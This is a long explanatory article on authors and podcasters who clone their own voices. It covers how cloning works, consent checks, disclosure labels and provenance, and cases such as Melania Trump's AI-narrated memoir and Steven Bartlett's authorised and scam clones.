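# Creators who clone their own voice or likeness: disclosure, labels, provenance and the audience's ability to spot fakes

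## How voice cloning works, and what a listener may want to know

Voice cloning uses software to make new speech that sounds like a particular person. Authors, podcasters and video makers now clone their own voices, for example to narrate a book, publish an episode in a language they do not speak, or correct a misspoken line without recording it again. A synthetic version of a person's voice or likeness is a self-clone, or authorised clone, if that person makes it or consents to it, and an unauthorised clone otherwise. Some creators also clone their face or body for video, and the result is called a digital double.

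Authorised and unauthorised voice clones are made with the same software, from the same sort of recording, by the same steps. They differ in whether the person whose voice was cloned consented, and no one can tell that from the sound.

### From a recording to a voice

Early speech synthesisers joined up recorded fragments of one speaker, so each new voice required a new database of recordings. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) traces the field from there to the statistical models of the 1990s, which were smoother but flat, and then to neural networks such as Google's WaveNet (2016), which produced far more natural speech. Many neural systems could still speak only in a fixed set of voices, because engineers gave each training speaker an entry in a table of numbers and a new speaker had no entry. Engineers solved this by using a network built for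 recognising speakers, according to *SPADE* (2026), a paper on detecting partly faked speech.

That borrowed network, the speaker encoder, turns a recording into a fixed-length list of numbers called the speaker embedding. It is trained to tell whether two recordings come from the same person, not to produce speech, so it learns to give similar embeddings to recordings of one speaker and dissimilar embeddings to recordings of different speakers. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity, a·b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common.

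An acoustic model then takes the embedding and the text to be spoken. It has been trained on recordings of many speakers, paired with their embeddings, so it has learned how speech varies with the embedding. Given the embedding of someone who was not in the training data, it can produce the text in roughly that person's voice without further training. The model outputs an intermediate description of the sound, often a spectrogram (a map of how much energy each frequency band carries from moment to moment), which a vocoder turns into audio. YourTTS, the system tested in *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025), can also use the encoder to check its output during training. The software computes the output's embedding, compares it with that of the real recording, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

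Newer systems often take the recording itself as input. VALL-E, a 2023 model that Sun and colleagues discuss, represents speech as a sequence of tokens, small units from a fixed inventory. It generates new speech by continuing the sample, much as a language model continues a text. The system in the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, can use either an embedding alone or a sample with its transcript. The embedding is fast enough for real-time use, while the sample and transcript better preserve the speaker's prosody, meaning the rhythm, stress and melody of speech.

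Continuing a sample can cause errors, though. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial Turkish system that first worked this way. Its users complained of skipped words, gaps and loops. The team switched to taking only the voice from the sample, and added automatic checks on each stretch of output. Across 200 test streams with the same texts, skipped words fell from 21.9% to 1.7%, and on clean samples the likeness to the speaker did not change.

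Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* that there is no evidence that a voice has a stable, unique imprint like a fingerprint. People produce speech anew each time, and it varies with age, mood, health, speaking style and microphone. Embeddings pick up some of this variation along with the speaker. A clone is therefore closer to a model of how someone sounded on one occasion, in one room. ElevenLabs, one of the main sellers of cloning software, tells customers in its guide *Voice cloning* that noise or an odd recording environment in the sample affects the result, and that a voice cloned from calm narration may sound different when the script calls for strong emotion.

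### Seconds of audio, or hours of it

Companies sell two grades of voice clone. For an instant clone, the model stays unchanged, and a sample of the speaker's voice guides it as it generates speech. For a trained clone, which ElevenLabs and Saygili's team both call "professional", the company fine-tunes the model, adjusting its internal parameters using the speaker's recordings.

| | Instant clone | Trained clone |
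|---|---|---|
| What the recording does | steers an unchanged model | changes the model's parameters |
| Audio, ElevenLabs | 10 seconds at least, 1–2 minutes advised | 30 minutes to 3 hours |
| Audio, Saygili and colleagues | 3–30 seconds | 1–5 minutes |
| Cosine similarity to the speaker, Saygili and colleagues | about 0.65 | about 0.77 |

The figures for how much audio ElevenLabs needs come from the company itself and reflect what it considers good results. Other models need less. Qwen3-TTS and the model in *Voxtral TTS* (2026), from the French company Mistral, both clone a voice from three seconds of speech. In blind comparisons, native speakers preferred Voxtral's clones to those of an ElevenLabs model 68.4% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how close either comes to the real person's voice.

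A trained clone doesn't seem to need hours of audio either. Saygili and colleagues trained theirs in about two minutes of computing, and one speaker's clone scored higher when trained on 78 seconds of speech (0.72) than on 580 seconds (0.68). They suspect that a match between recording sessions mattered more than the amount of audio, which fits with embeddings reflecting the room as well as the speaker.

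The same team runs a consent check that compares embeddings, and there a cutoff of 0.45 turned away 0.5% of genuine speakers and let through 0.45% of impostor pairs. Scores of 0.65 and 0.77 are both well above that cutoff, so the software would accept even the instant clone as the same person. These scores are averages over four speakers, and they measure similarity as judged by software. The team has not yet run a listening test with many listeners, so the scores don't show how often the clones would fool people.

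### Who supplies the words, and who the performance

The simplest use of a cloned voice is reading a text aloud. BeyondWords, for instance, sells publishers audio versions of their text in the cloned voices of "your journalists, podcast hosts, or other chosen speakers". The software generates the pauses, emphasis and warmth, guided by a sample of the person's voice. The cloned person provides the voice and perhaps their approval, but may never have spoken, or even read, the sentences the audience hears.

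Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. One person speaks, and the software replaces that person's voice with another's. The software must separate what was said from who said it. AutoVC, one design that Sun and colleagues describe, compresses the speech until little information about the speaker remains, then rebuilds it with the target's embedding. The original speaker supplies both the words and the performance. According to *Voice changer*, ElevenLabs' guide to its conversion tool, whispers, laughs, accents and emotional cues all carry over from the source recording.

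How much of a cloned recording is the creator's own work depends largely on who records the original take. A podcaster with a poor microphone might convert a rough take into a clean clone of their own voice. The sound is then synthetic, but the words and delivery are entirely theirs. If an assistant records the take, the podcaster contributes only the voice. In both cases, the audience receives a file in the podcaster's voice.

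Dubbing into another language mixes the contributions further. Adobe, which sells a dubbing tool, describes the usual steps as transcribing the dialogue with speech recognition, translating the text, speaking it in a synthetic voice and fitting the timing to the video. A transcript loses hesitation, emphasis and energy. ElevenLabs' *Introducing Dubbing v2* presents a model that works from the original performance as well as the transcript, and transfers the speaker's tone and pacing to the new language.

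In a dubbed video, the ideas and most of the performance are the speaker's, but the translator, normally a program, chooses the words. ElevenLabs' system adapts translations so that they sound natural when spoken and stay in step with the video. Users can also change the transcript or translation and regenerate a single segment, so an editor may have written some of what the speaker appears to say. According to ElevenLabs' *Dubbing*, users set how closely the dub matches the original voice on a scale from 0 to 10, with a default of 7. Higher settings sound more like the original voice but can carry over more of its accent, while lower ones sound more natural in the new language. A speaker who does not know that language cannot check the result without help.

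### Three questions about one recording

A listener who recognises a voice may have three separate questions: whether the sound is synthetic, whether the person authorised it, and whether the words are that person's own.

A retired footballer might approve a clone of his voice to read his ghostwritten memoir. The audio would be synthetic and authorised, but the words would be the ghostwriter's. If he read the book in a studio himself, the audio would be real, but the words would still be the ghostwriter's. If a stranger cloned his voice without permission and had the clone read a newspaper column he had written, the audio would be synthetic and unauthorised, but the words would be his own.

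Audiences lived with ghostwriting long before voice cloning existed, but cloning removes some evidence that the named author has read the book. If a footballer records his ghostwritten book in a studio, the recording shows at least that he spoke each sentence and so had a chance to object to it. Narration by his voice clone does not show this, so a listener who wants to know whether he has read the book must find out some other way.

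A recording can be partly synthetic, because editing tools can replace a few words in a genuine one. A podcast with one repaired sentence, for example, may contain perhaps four seconds of synthetic speech. The dataset in *SPADE* is meant to help detectors find which part of a clip is fake.

Authorisation is harder still to establish from outside, because all the evidence lies with the speaker, the person who made the clone and the company whose tool they used. Companies do run checks. For a trained clone, Saygili and colleagues require the voice's owner to read a random sentence aloud in the browser within 15 minutes, and software compares the reading with the uploaded recordings. Their service refuses to synthesise any sentence that is awaiting such a reading, because an instant clone could otherwise pass the test. For an instant clone, they ask only for the user's statement of consent,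 which they acknowledge is a gap. ElevenLabs also uses a live check, but concedes that it shows the requester was present and taking part without guaranteeing that the recording is theirs.

These checks apply only within a company's own service. Mistral and the Qwen team have both released models that anyone can download, and a person who runs one at home sees no consent screen. Consenting to a clone is also not the same as consenting to every sentence it later speaks, since a creator may approve the voice once and never see the scripts.

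*Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) reports two studies in which artificial characters spoke with the cloned voice of someone familiar to the listener. The voice brought that person to mind, but there was little sign that listeners attributed the person's traits to the character. The characters were obviously artificial, which may have limited this transfer, so the finding may not apply to a podcast, where listeners have no such reminder. It does suggest that a familiar voice mainly conveys who is supposed to be speaking, which cloning makes uncertain.

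### Telling people, and telling machines

There are four common means of passing on some of this information:

- A spoken or visible notice is part of the content or sits right next to it, like the plain-language spoken disclaimer that, according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*, a new European code asks for in audio.
- A platform label is a notice that the site hosting the content displays with it, on the strength of the uploader's declaration or of the site's own detection.
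- Signed metadata is a record attached to the file of where the content came from and how someone made or edited it, with a cryptographic signature that exposes later tampering (Content Credentials are the main example here).
- A hidden watermark is a slight change to the sound or image itself, which people can hardly notice and which detection software can find, though with some rate of error.

People can see or hear notices and labels, but they need software to read metadata and watermarks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (June 2026) assigns the machine-readable marks to the companies that make the tools, and the labels to those who use the tools to publish deep fakes. A machine-readable mark may never reach the audience. For example, Saygili and colleagues' service marks each response as AI-generated in its headers, the technical data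 sent with a reply to the customer's software. Someone who later hears the audio on a phone line or in a podcast does not see the headers, and the service does not yet add a watermark.

Watermarks, metadata and spoken disclosures differ in how much information they can carry. NIST, the US government's standards institute, notes in a 2024 report that a watermark may encode nothing beyond its own presence, which shows only that a given system generated the audio. Metadata or a spoken sentence can carry more, such as a statement that the speaker approved the clone or wrote the text. If someone signs that statement, software can confirm that nobody has altered it since, but its truth still depends on the person who made it.

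## A memoir read by its author's cloned voice: Melania Trump's audiobook

On 22 May 2025 Melania Trump, the US first lady, released an audiobook of her 2024 memoir, *Melania*, read by a clone of her voice that ElevenLabs built. The English edition lasts seven hours and one minute and cost $25 at launch, according to Gomez and Walsh (2025), in *Melania Trump releases audiobook of memoir created with artificial intelligence*. People could buy it on her personal website or listen in ElevenReader, the ElevenLabs app that reads texts aloud.

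### The notice and where it stood

Melania Trump's website described the audiobook as "created entirely with artificial intelligence". The Daily Beast quoted the next sentence, which begins "The narrator is an AI-generated replica of Melania Trump's voice" and adds that she directed and supervised its making. The site also sold the audiobook, so buyers there could read this before paying. On X she announced it as "Melania -- The AI Audiobook", narrated "using artificial intelligence in my own voice", but the title on her site was "Melania: The Audiobook". ElevenLabs' announcement, *Melania Trump brings her #1 New York Times Best Seller memoir*, credits the reading to her "official AI voice".

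All of these are written notices outside the recording. Neither the ABC News report by Gomez and Walsh nor The Hill's *Melania Trump releases audiobook of her memoir 'created entirely' with AI* (2025) mentions a spoken notice inside it, and a clip shared without the web page loses the written ones. A similar problem arose on the first day, when Trump posted a promotional video in which a voice says "My story. My perspective. The truth." ABC attributed the line to "the narrator", while The Express Tribune, in *Future of publishing*, said it was unclear whether the voice was really hers or the replica.

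The notice on Melania Trump's site makes it very clear that the voice is synthetic. There is also good evidence that she authorised it, because she announced the book from her own account and sold it on her own site. The word "official" is weaker evidence, since anyone can type it. Evidence of authorisation was useful because people had misused ElevenLabs' software before. Gizmodo's *AI Melania Will Narrate the Audiobook of Her Memoir* (2025) recalls that users of the forum 4chan had made it speak hateful material in celebrities' voices, after which ElevenLabs said it had tightened its rules so that customers could clone only themselves. Three days before the release, Melania Trump had attended the signing of the Take It Down Act, a US law against publishing sexual images without the subject's consent, and warned there that new technologies "can be weaponized".

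The notices don't settle whether the words are Melania Trump's own. In the statement printed by The Hill, she says ElevenLabs developed the replica "under my strict supervision", which refers to the making of the voice. She may also have listened to all seven hours and corrected them, but she doesn't claim that in the statement or address who wrote the text. The audiobook is no worse than the printed book in this respect, since the printed cover also gives her name without identifying who helped.

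A Spanish edition followed on 1 December 2025. ElevenLabs' *Melania* (2025) credits the reading to her "authorized AI-generated voice replica" and promises a voice "faithful to her speaking style". As in a dubbed video, a translator chose the exact words. Futurism notes that she has claimed to be fluent in five languages, so she may be better able than most authors to check a foreign edition, but the announcement names neither a translator nor anyone who checked the text.

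### Why a memoir is different

The choice of narrator matters more for a memoir than for a novel, because an author reading her own memoir is something close to a witness telling listeners what happened. A studio reading shows that she spoke every sentence, and it may also reveal how she feels about what she is saying.

According to Futurism, *Melania* covers the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania. If Melania Trump had read that chapter in a studio, a falter or an oddly flat delivery would have been some evidence of how the memory affects her. In the audiobook, a falter reflects only the model and the voice sample it worked from. The book also defends abortion rights, which put her at odds with her husband's politics. Some listeners would care whether she was willing to say those sentences aloud, and they can't tell from the cloned narration.

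A studio reading is a performance too, with retakes and edits, and actors often read other people's memoirs without anyone mistaking the actor's emotion for the author's. But listeners can tell the two apart because the actor's voice isn't the author's. A clone removes that reminder, so the label has to replace it. Listeners who think the testimony is entirely in the words will find a disclosed clone harmless. I suspect that many people who choose the audio edition of a memoir don't think so, though that is a guess about their motives.

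### The case for cloning

Independent authors most often cite cost as the argument for AI narration. *Explaining AI narration* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ACX, Audible's marketplace for authors and narrators, has put the going rate at roughly $200 per finished hour for narration and another $200 for editing and mastering. At those rates a seven-hour memoir costs about $2,800. In a June 2025 episode of The Creative Penn, a podcast for independent authors, the producer Simon Patrick put the cost of making an audiobook with ElevenLabs at $100 to $200 plus a few days of work. Patrick sells AI audiobook services, so he has an interest in a low estimate, but the gap is wide. The podcast's host, Joanna Penn, said in the same episode that for most authors the choice is "AI or nothing".

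"Nothing" is a slight overstatement, since ACX also lets a narrator work for a share of the royalties instead of a fee. Patrick turned that down because it ties the book to Audible for seven years and leaves the author 20%. A stronger objection is that low cost favours any synthetic voice, and a stock voice costs no more than a clone of the author. The cost argument also has little bearing on Trump, whose memoir topped the *New York Times* hardcover nonfiction list and, according to Gizmodo, sold about 85,000 hardcovers in its first week.

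Cloning also saves time, though less than it first appears to. Penn used her own voice clone to narrate her novella *Death Valley*, and editing the six-and-a-half-hour recording took 18 hours. Patrick says nonfiction needs far less correction, perhaps a single listen. An author who wants to vouch for every sentence of a memoir as long as Trump's would still have to listen for seven hours.

The case for cloning is stronger when the author is ill or disabled. An author who can no longer speak, or who cannot sit through days of recording, may have no other way to be heard in their own voice. But consent and checking get harder as the author becomes less able to take part, and after the author's death both fall to other people. ElevenReader already offers works by Maya Angelou and Richard Feynman, both dead, in AI versions of their voices.

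Voice cloning can also produce foreign-language editions, which few authors could record themselves. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that Audible planned to offer speech-to-speech translation from English into Spanish, French, Italian and German that keeps the original narrator's voice. TechRadar's *Audible's AI narration sounds impressive* favors human narration but rates translation as the best use of the AI kind. Listeners still have to trust that the translation is accurate.

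### The case against it

Voice actors worry about losing skilled jobs and about clones that infringe their rights in their voices, according to *From cloning romance authors to YouTube piracy, AI is transforming audiobooks* (Weber, 2026). An author who clones her voice to read her own memoir often displaces only herself and a studio engineer. Narrators lose more when publishers get used to synthetic narration in general, which has grown quickly. Audible had more than 40,000 titles in its stock synthetic voices by May 2024, TechSpot reported, and more than 60,000 a year later, according to a Bloomberg figure that Futurism cites.

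Audible responds that most of these books would never have had a narrator. Its chief executive, Bob Carrigan, told Publishers Weekly that only 2% to 5% of books exist in audio. Audible's claim is plausible for self-published backlists, but we can't tell from that figure how many of their authors would otherwise have hired someone.

The worry about rights has a precedent. Narrators discovered that an agreement from the audiobook distributor Findaway Voices let Apple train machine-learning models on their recordings. After the performers' union SAG-AFTRA stepped in, the companies agreed in February 2023 to stop, Rijo reports. Companies now offer narrators a role instead. The marketplace ACX invited a small group of US narrators to make replicas of their voices, choose which books the replicas read and edit the results (*Now in Beta*, 2025). Under the royalty option, the narrator gets 10% and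 the rights holder 30%, or 12.5% and 37.5%, so the narrator gets a quarter of their combined share.

Patrick's daughter Abby, whose voice ElevenLabs customers know as "Amelia", earns enough from licensing it that she left her job to write full time. Patrick says hers is the most popular British female voice on the service, so few others can expect to earn as much. He also says that a voice earns real money only if its owner switches off a filter on what it may say and agrees to give up to two years' notice before withdrawing it. Those terms suit a stock narrator but would be very bad for a memoirist.

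Listeners' objections are harder to measure. The TechRadar reviewer's preference reflects one person's opinion, and the 3.83 Goodreads rating that Gizmodo quotes for *Melania* is for the book, not the clone's reading of it. Authors are divided. Ana Maria Allessi, who runs Hachette Audio, told Publishers Weekly that many authors had asked the company how it could support them in using AI voices.

### What the shops put on the page

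The Audio Publishers Association's *AI Narration Naming Guidelines for audiobooks* (2024), which the US body wrote with its British counterpart, distinguish an "AI Voice", built from many unidentified speakers, from an "Authorized Voice Replica", built from licensed samples of one person. They reserve the word "cloning" for copying without permission. The publisher enters the type of voice in the book's metadata, and the shop is supposed to print it after the narrator's name, as in "Jane Smith (Authorized Voice Replica)". Under the guidelines, publishers should consider the label once AI supplies more than 10% of a voice, so a memoir with a few repaired sentences would go unmarked. The guidelines are recommendations, separate from any legal duty such as the EU's rules on deep fakes.

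Audible comes fairly close to this. According to its *Listen to titles with virtual voice*, every book that uses a stock voice shows "Narrator: Virtual Voice" in the narrator field. For replicas, ACX's *Voice Replica Production FAQ for rights holders* gives the wording "Narrated by Narrator's voice replica", where the person's name presumably replaces "Narrator". The replica programme is still a limited beta, and ACX otherwise bars text-to-speech that it hasn't authorised. An author who clones her voice with another company's software therefore can't ordinarily sell the result through ACX, even if she labels it clearly.

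Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, supplies the same shop. Amazon's *Learn more about audiobooks with virtual voice* lists 80 ready-made voices but no option for authors to use their own, and it says that the audiobooks are "clearly labeled". Prices run from $3.99 to $14.99, well below the $25 for Trump's audiobook. Authors still need an invitation under Amazon's *Terms and Conditions for the Beta Version of Audiobooks with Virtual Voice*, updated in October 2026.

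Spotify accepts audiobooks narrated by voice clones made elsewhere but doesn't distinguish them from books in other digital voices. Spotify's *Digital voice narration* tells uploaders to tick a box, and the company then adds a sentence to the top of the book's description. BusinessGhana's *Spotify Looks to Expand AI Narrated Audiobooks On Its Platform* gives the sentence as "This audiobook is narrated by a digital voice". Penn's novella, narrated in her own cloned voice, therefore gets the same sentence as a book whose author picked a voice from a menu. Spotify also has free tools that turn a manuscript into an audiobook with ElevenLabs voices, up to five per author, and in November 2026 it opened them to 21 more markets. Albanese (2026) reports in *Spotify Expands Audiobook Creation Tools for Indie Authors to 21 New Markets* that books made with these tools carry a "Digital Voice" label.

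Descriptions of Apple's digitally narrated books must open with a sentence crediting "a digital voice based on a human narrator". That could describe a replica of the author, but it refers to Apple's house voices, which have names such as Madison and Jackson. Storytel, a Swedish audiobook service, follows the trade guidelines most closely and reserves the right to remove AI work that publishers haven't labelled.

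| Shop or service | Label | Place | Separates a named person's clone from a stock voice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audible, virtual voice (including Amazon self-publishing) | "Narrator: Virtual Voice" | Narrator field | Yes, since replicas have their own label |
| Audible, voice replica | "Narrated by [name]'s voice replica" | Narrator field | Yes |
| Spotify, uploaded books | "This audiobook is narrated by a digital voice" | Start of description | No |
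| Apple Books | "a digital voice based on a human narrator" | Start of description | No |
| Storytel | "(AI voice)" or "(Authorized voice replica)" after the name | Narrator field | Yes |
| ElevenReader, for *Melania* | "official AI voice"; "authorized AI-generated voice replica" | ElevenLabs' announcements | Yes, for this book |

Even the better labels name the voice's owner but don't identify that person as the author. A listener has to notice that the same name appears on the author and narrator lines, which works for a celebrity but less well for a novelist who writes under a pen name.

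The narrator may not be fixed in ElevenReader, an app that lets users have any book, article or PDF read to them in a voice they choose. ElevenLabs offers the voices of Judy Garland, Laurence Olivier and John Wayne, so a user can load someone else's memoir and hear it read in Olivier's voice.

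## One podcaster's voice in three synthetic uses: Steven Bartlett

Steven Bartlett hosts *The Diary of a CEO*, an interview podcast, and appears as an investor on the BBC's *Dragons' Den*. Synthetic versions of him have appeared in at least three settings. Spotify translated real interviews he had conducted. His company used a clone of his voice to read scripts for a new show. Scammers made a video, without his consent, in which he seemed to offer stock tips.

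### Interviews in Spanish

In September 2023 Spotify announced a pilot to translate English podcasts into Spanish, French and German, "all in the podcaster's voice". Fortune (2023) reported that Spotify developed the tool using OpenAI's voice generation. Five hosts took part, including Bartlett. The first three Spanish episodes included his interview with Dr Mindy Pelz.

Bartlett had held that conversation, so the translation added no new questions or statements, though software chose the exact Spanish wording, as in most AI dubs.

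Listeners found the dubs on the player screen of a supported episode or in the app's Voice Translations Hub. Anyone who found an episode there could see it was a translation. A copy shared outside the app would lose that context, just as a clip of *Melania* loses the notice on the web page.

A host's consent to a clone of his own voice can't cover his guest's. In its announcement, Spotify discusses only the podcasters' voices. It doesn't say what voice Pelz has in Spanish or whether she agreed to it. The same goes for Yuval Noah Harari and Kristen Bell, the guests in the other two episodes.

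### A show read by his clone

*100 CEOs with Steven Bartlett* (2025) is an animated series about entrepreneurs such as Steve Jobs and Richard Branson, narrated by a clone of Bartlett. His company FlightStory Studio made it with software from Runway, ElevenLabs and Wondercraft, according to *Steven Bartlett's New Podcast Is Hosted By His AI Clone* (Katsha, 2025), which draws on reporting by Business Insider.

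The description of *100 CEOs with Steven Bartlett* on Apple Podcasts includes the notice "written by me, Steven Bartlett, brought to life by AI". This discloses more about authorship than Trump's website did, because Bartlett claims to be the writer. Other accounts are a little looser. Katsha reports that he writes the initial scripts. Georgie Holt, who co-founded the studio with him, described him as "still very involved in the scripting and the writing" and added that AI did everything else. Her description leaves open whether other people, or a chatbot, also worked on the scripts.

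The notice is vaguer about the sound. "Brought to life by AI" could refer to the animation or the music, and a new listener might well assume that Bartlett had read the scripts himself. "Read by an AI copy of my voice" would be clearer and fit in the same space.

The show seems to have a small audience. The Apple page lists five episodes, and Podnews' *100 CEOs with Steven Bartlett* gives an Apple score of 3.5 from 17 ratings. By comparison, *The Diary of a CEO* has a following of 13 million, according to a *Los Angeles Times* passage reproduced on Slashdot. One self-described fan complained that "this just feels like an AI podcast with zero soul". Seventeen ratings are too few to show what listeners think of cloned narration, and the low score may reflect the scripts or the animation as much as the voice.

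### Stock tips on WhatsApp

The unauthorised video appeared on Instagram in April 2025. Fitzpatrick's MoneyWeek article, *Watch out for fake Steven Bartlett video*, describes a relaxed-looking Bartlett inviting viewers to a private WhatsApp group, where he would name stocks that were going to climb 35% in seven days. The pitch played on the market falls that followed President Trump's tariffs. Once someone joined, the scammers would try to get their contact details and could then target them repeatedly.

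Bartlett's team told Fitzpatrick "This is a scam" and said they were working with the platforms to remove the video and block the accounts behind it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1239* (2025) dates the report to 23 April. Other scammers had used Bartlett's image in fake adverts for get-rich-quick schemes and supplements, according to the consumer group Which? in *The celebrity ad scams you're most likely to see*.

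The video was convincing enough that Fitzpatrick wondered for a couple of seconds why Bartlett was doing this, though some other users suspected a fake. Katsha covered *100 CEOs* as a new show more than three months later, so Bartlett's official clone probably didn't make the scam more believable.

### What a follower could have checked

| | Spotify translation | *100 CEOs* | Instagram video |
|---|---|---|---|
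| Is it synthetic? | Yes, the voice | Yes, the voice and the animation | Yes, the whole clip |
| Did he authorise it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Are the words his? | Yes, as translated by software | Largely, by his own and his partner's account | No |
| Notice | Its place among Spotify's translations | "brought to life by AI" | None reported |
| Best available check | The original English episode | On-the-record statements by his company | The account that posted it, and the promise it made |

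The translation is the easiest to check. The original is on the same service, and anyone who knows both languages can compare the two.

A follower could confirm that *100 CEOs* was official because Holt had talked to the press about it. The show page is weaker evidence, since it lists the creator as "100 CEOs" and a stranger could have written the same description. Nobody outside the company can check who wrote the scripts.

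Fitzpatrick suggests several things to look for in a suspicious video, including lips that don't match the words, odd blinking and an unnatural background. These signs will become less useful as the software improves. Her other two checks, who is posting the video and whether the message is out of character, should last longer. A follower could have looked for the video on Bartlett's own accounts. The promised return was also a giveaway, since a 35% gain repeated every week would turn £100 into about £600 million within a year, and checking the promise this way works even when the video is genuine.

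An official label like the one on *100 CEOs* probably wouldn't have helped with the fraud, because scammers don't label their fakes. It might even hurt, because followers who learn that Bartlett's clones always come with a notice may take a video without one for real footage. Scammers could also copy the notice and present "Bartlett's AI" as the source of the tips, which would explain away any bad lip-syncing. A label that the platform adds is harder to avoid, but it depends on the platform spotting the fake, and Fitzpatrick judged that Meta's technology was "clearly not catching it all".

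The person about to join the WhatsApp group mainly needed to know whether Bartlett stood behind the offer. Which? describes a simpler defence from Martin Lewis, a British consumer champion, who keeps repeating that he never appears in online adverts, so any that show him are scams. A podcaster who reads out sponsors' messages can't make that promise. He could still promise never to give stock tips, and followers could apply that rule without knowing anything about AI.

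### What podcast platforms ask for

Apple has the stricter rule of the two biggest podcast platforms. Guideline 1.11 of its *Content Requirements* covers synthetic voices, AI-generated hosts and AI replicas of real people. Creators who use them "must prominently disclose this to audiences in the content and metadata", both for each episode and for the show. Metadata here means the titles and descriptions that appear in the app. Apple may label or remove a show that breaks the rules, or suspend the account.

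Apple previously asked for disclosure only when AI generated "a material portion of the podcast's audio", and accepted it at the episode "and/or" show level. *AI-Generated Content in Podcasting*, a guide from the podcast host RSS.com, still described the "material portion" test as the rule in early 2026. Under the old wording, a podcaster who repaired one sentence with a cloned voice could reasonably say nothing, but the new wording, read literally, calls for a notice.

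The current description of *100 CEOs* would not satisfy the new rule, which requires each episode to have its own notice, including in the content itself. Podcasters could easily miss the need for a notice in the content. Gaddis (2026), in the trade newsletter Sounds Profitable, summarises the guideline as a duty to disclose in the metadata and doesn't mention the content.

Apple covers consent in a separate guideline, 1.4, which bars creators from pretending to be someone else without permission. Neither guideline deals with who wrote the words.

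Spotify's podcast policy is almost the reverse of Apple's disclosure rule. In *Podcast content that impersonates another creator's likeness*, Spotify promises to remove replicas of a creator's voice or image made without permission, "whether that's using AI cloning or any other method". Calling the replica an "AI version" of the creator doesn't exempt it, although there are exceptions for some parody. The policy defines "clone" as a copy made without permission, so it doesn't cover a host's copy of his own voice, and it doesn't require anyone to tell listeners. Oddly, Spotify's audiobook rules do make uploaders declare a digital voice. Spotify applies the podcast policy to claims it receives, so someone first has to notice the fake and complain.

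| Case | Apple Podcasts | Spotify's impersonation policy |
|---|---|---|
| Host's own clone, with a notice | Allowed | Allowed |
| Host's own clone, no notice | Breaks 1.11 | Not covered |
| Stranger's clone of a host, labelled "AI version" | Breaks 1.4 if it poses as the host | Removed on a claim, parody aside |
| Stranger's clone of a host, no notice | Breaks 1.4 and 1.11 | Removed on a claim, parody aside |

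In May 2026, Spotify's *Building a More Trusted Podcast Experience for Creators and Listeners* introduced a signal that bears more directly on authorisation, the "Verified by Spotify" badge. This green tick marks a show as the official presence of a creator, publisher or brand. To be eligible, a show needs sustained listening, good standing under Spotify's policies and evidence that its audience isn't made up of bots, so a new show would struggle to qualify even if it were genuine. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, points out that Spotify hasn't published how, or whether, it checks that the voice on a show belongs to the named host. The badge could therefore help a listener tell the real *Diary of a CEO* from an impostor's copy, but it wouldn't reveal whether Bartlett or his clone was speaking.

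Acast, which hosts podcasts and sells advertising on them, has the disclosure rules that come closest to naming Bartlett's two authorised uses. Its *Use of AI in podcasting* requires creators to disclose, in both the audio file and the description, when they translate a podcast with AI or replicate a host's voice for an episode. Smaller uses that still imitate reality need only a line in the description.

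Acast also bans using AI to "make it appear that a real person says or does something" they did not. This presumably refers to deceptive uses, since Acast elsewhere allows a disclosed replica of a host. Taken literally, though, it would rule out any cloned narration, because the host never spoke the sentences. YouTube, where *100 CEOs* also runs, does not ask creators to label voice-overs made with a clone of their own voice.

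### Writers and hosts who narrate with their own clone

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, began offering his columns as a podcast in January 2026. Readers had been asking for one for years, but he didn't want to record each edition after writing it. Some suggested that he clone his voice, and many already listened through text-to-speech apps. In *What I learned while cloning my own voice*, he says that the clone narrates the columns and that each episode discloses this.

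Newton first trained a clone on audio from *Hard Fork*, the podcast where he chats with a friend about the news. It sounded far too excited for his columns. He then read old columns aloud and used the recordings to train a new clone with ElevenLabs, and his friends agreed that it sounded exactly like him. It still put emphasis in the wrong places and once read "CEOs" as separate letters. Early listeners called it boring.

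Newton's case raises the fewest problems of the group, because he writes the columns himself and every episode carries a notice. He also plans to add question-and-answer sessions for paying subscribers in his real voice. The notice in each episode will then matter more, because one general notice on the feed wouldn't tell subscribers whether they were hearing his real voice or the clone.

Coyne (2025) uses a much simpler disclosure on a blog, introducing two recordings as "my cloned voice reading part of a blog post" and giving the date of the original post. Readers learn from this that the voice is synthetic, whose it is and where the text came from.

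The writer of the newsletter Creator Craft, who gives his name as Jacob, went further and named his clone NotJacob. His edition *I'm an AI That Sounds Like My Creator* opens with a disclaimer that "this newsletter edition was not planned or written by a human". Creators rarely volunteer that the words aren't theirs, and most platform rules don't require it. The name also makes it hard to mistake the clone's opinions for Jacob's. Such a name works for a one-off experiment, but a host who wants listeners to feel at home with him is unlikely to choose one.

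The podcaster Noah Kagan used AI to write a podcast script as well as to voice it. In *I cloned my voice for a podcast*, he explains that the chatbot Claude turned a colleague's document into an article, which he edited, and then turned the article into a script. He added a personal touch, uploaded two hours of old episodes to ElevenLabs and sent the result to his editor. Kagan thought it sounded like him. The editor first thought Kagan was ill, then that he was reading a script, and by the end realized it was AI.

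The editor advised against releasing it. He mentioned another podcast whose listeners had complained after AI changed only a few sentences. Kagan instead included the fake in a later episode that explained the experiment, and promised to tell listeners if he ever used AI on the show again. The editor knew Kagan's voice unusually well and the unfamiliar writing was also a clue, so a casual listener might not have noticed anything.

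Audiences don't always respond well to disclosure. Erica Mandy, who hosts the daily news podcast *The Newsworthy*, lost her voice to laryngitis and had no stand-in. She recorded the episode hoarsely, then used ElevenLabs to replace her voice with a stock female one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Swarm of AI bots is disrupting podcast industry* (2025), she told listeners from the start that she was ill. Some asked if she was all right, one fan told her never to do it again, and most weren't sure what to think. Mandy didn't clone her own voice, but the episode kept her delivery, which Bartlett's *100 CEOs* lacks even though it uses his voice.

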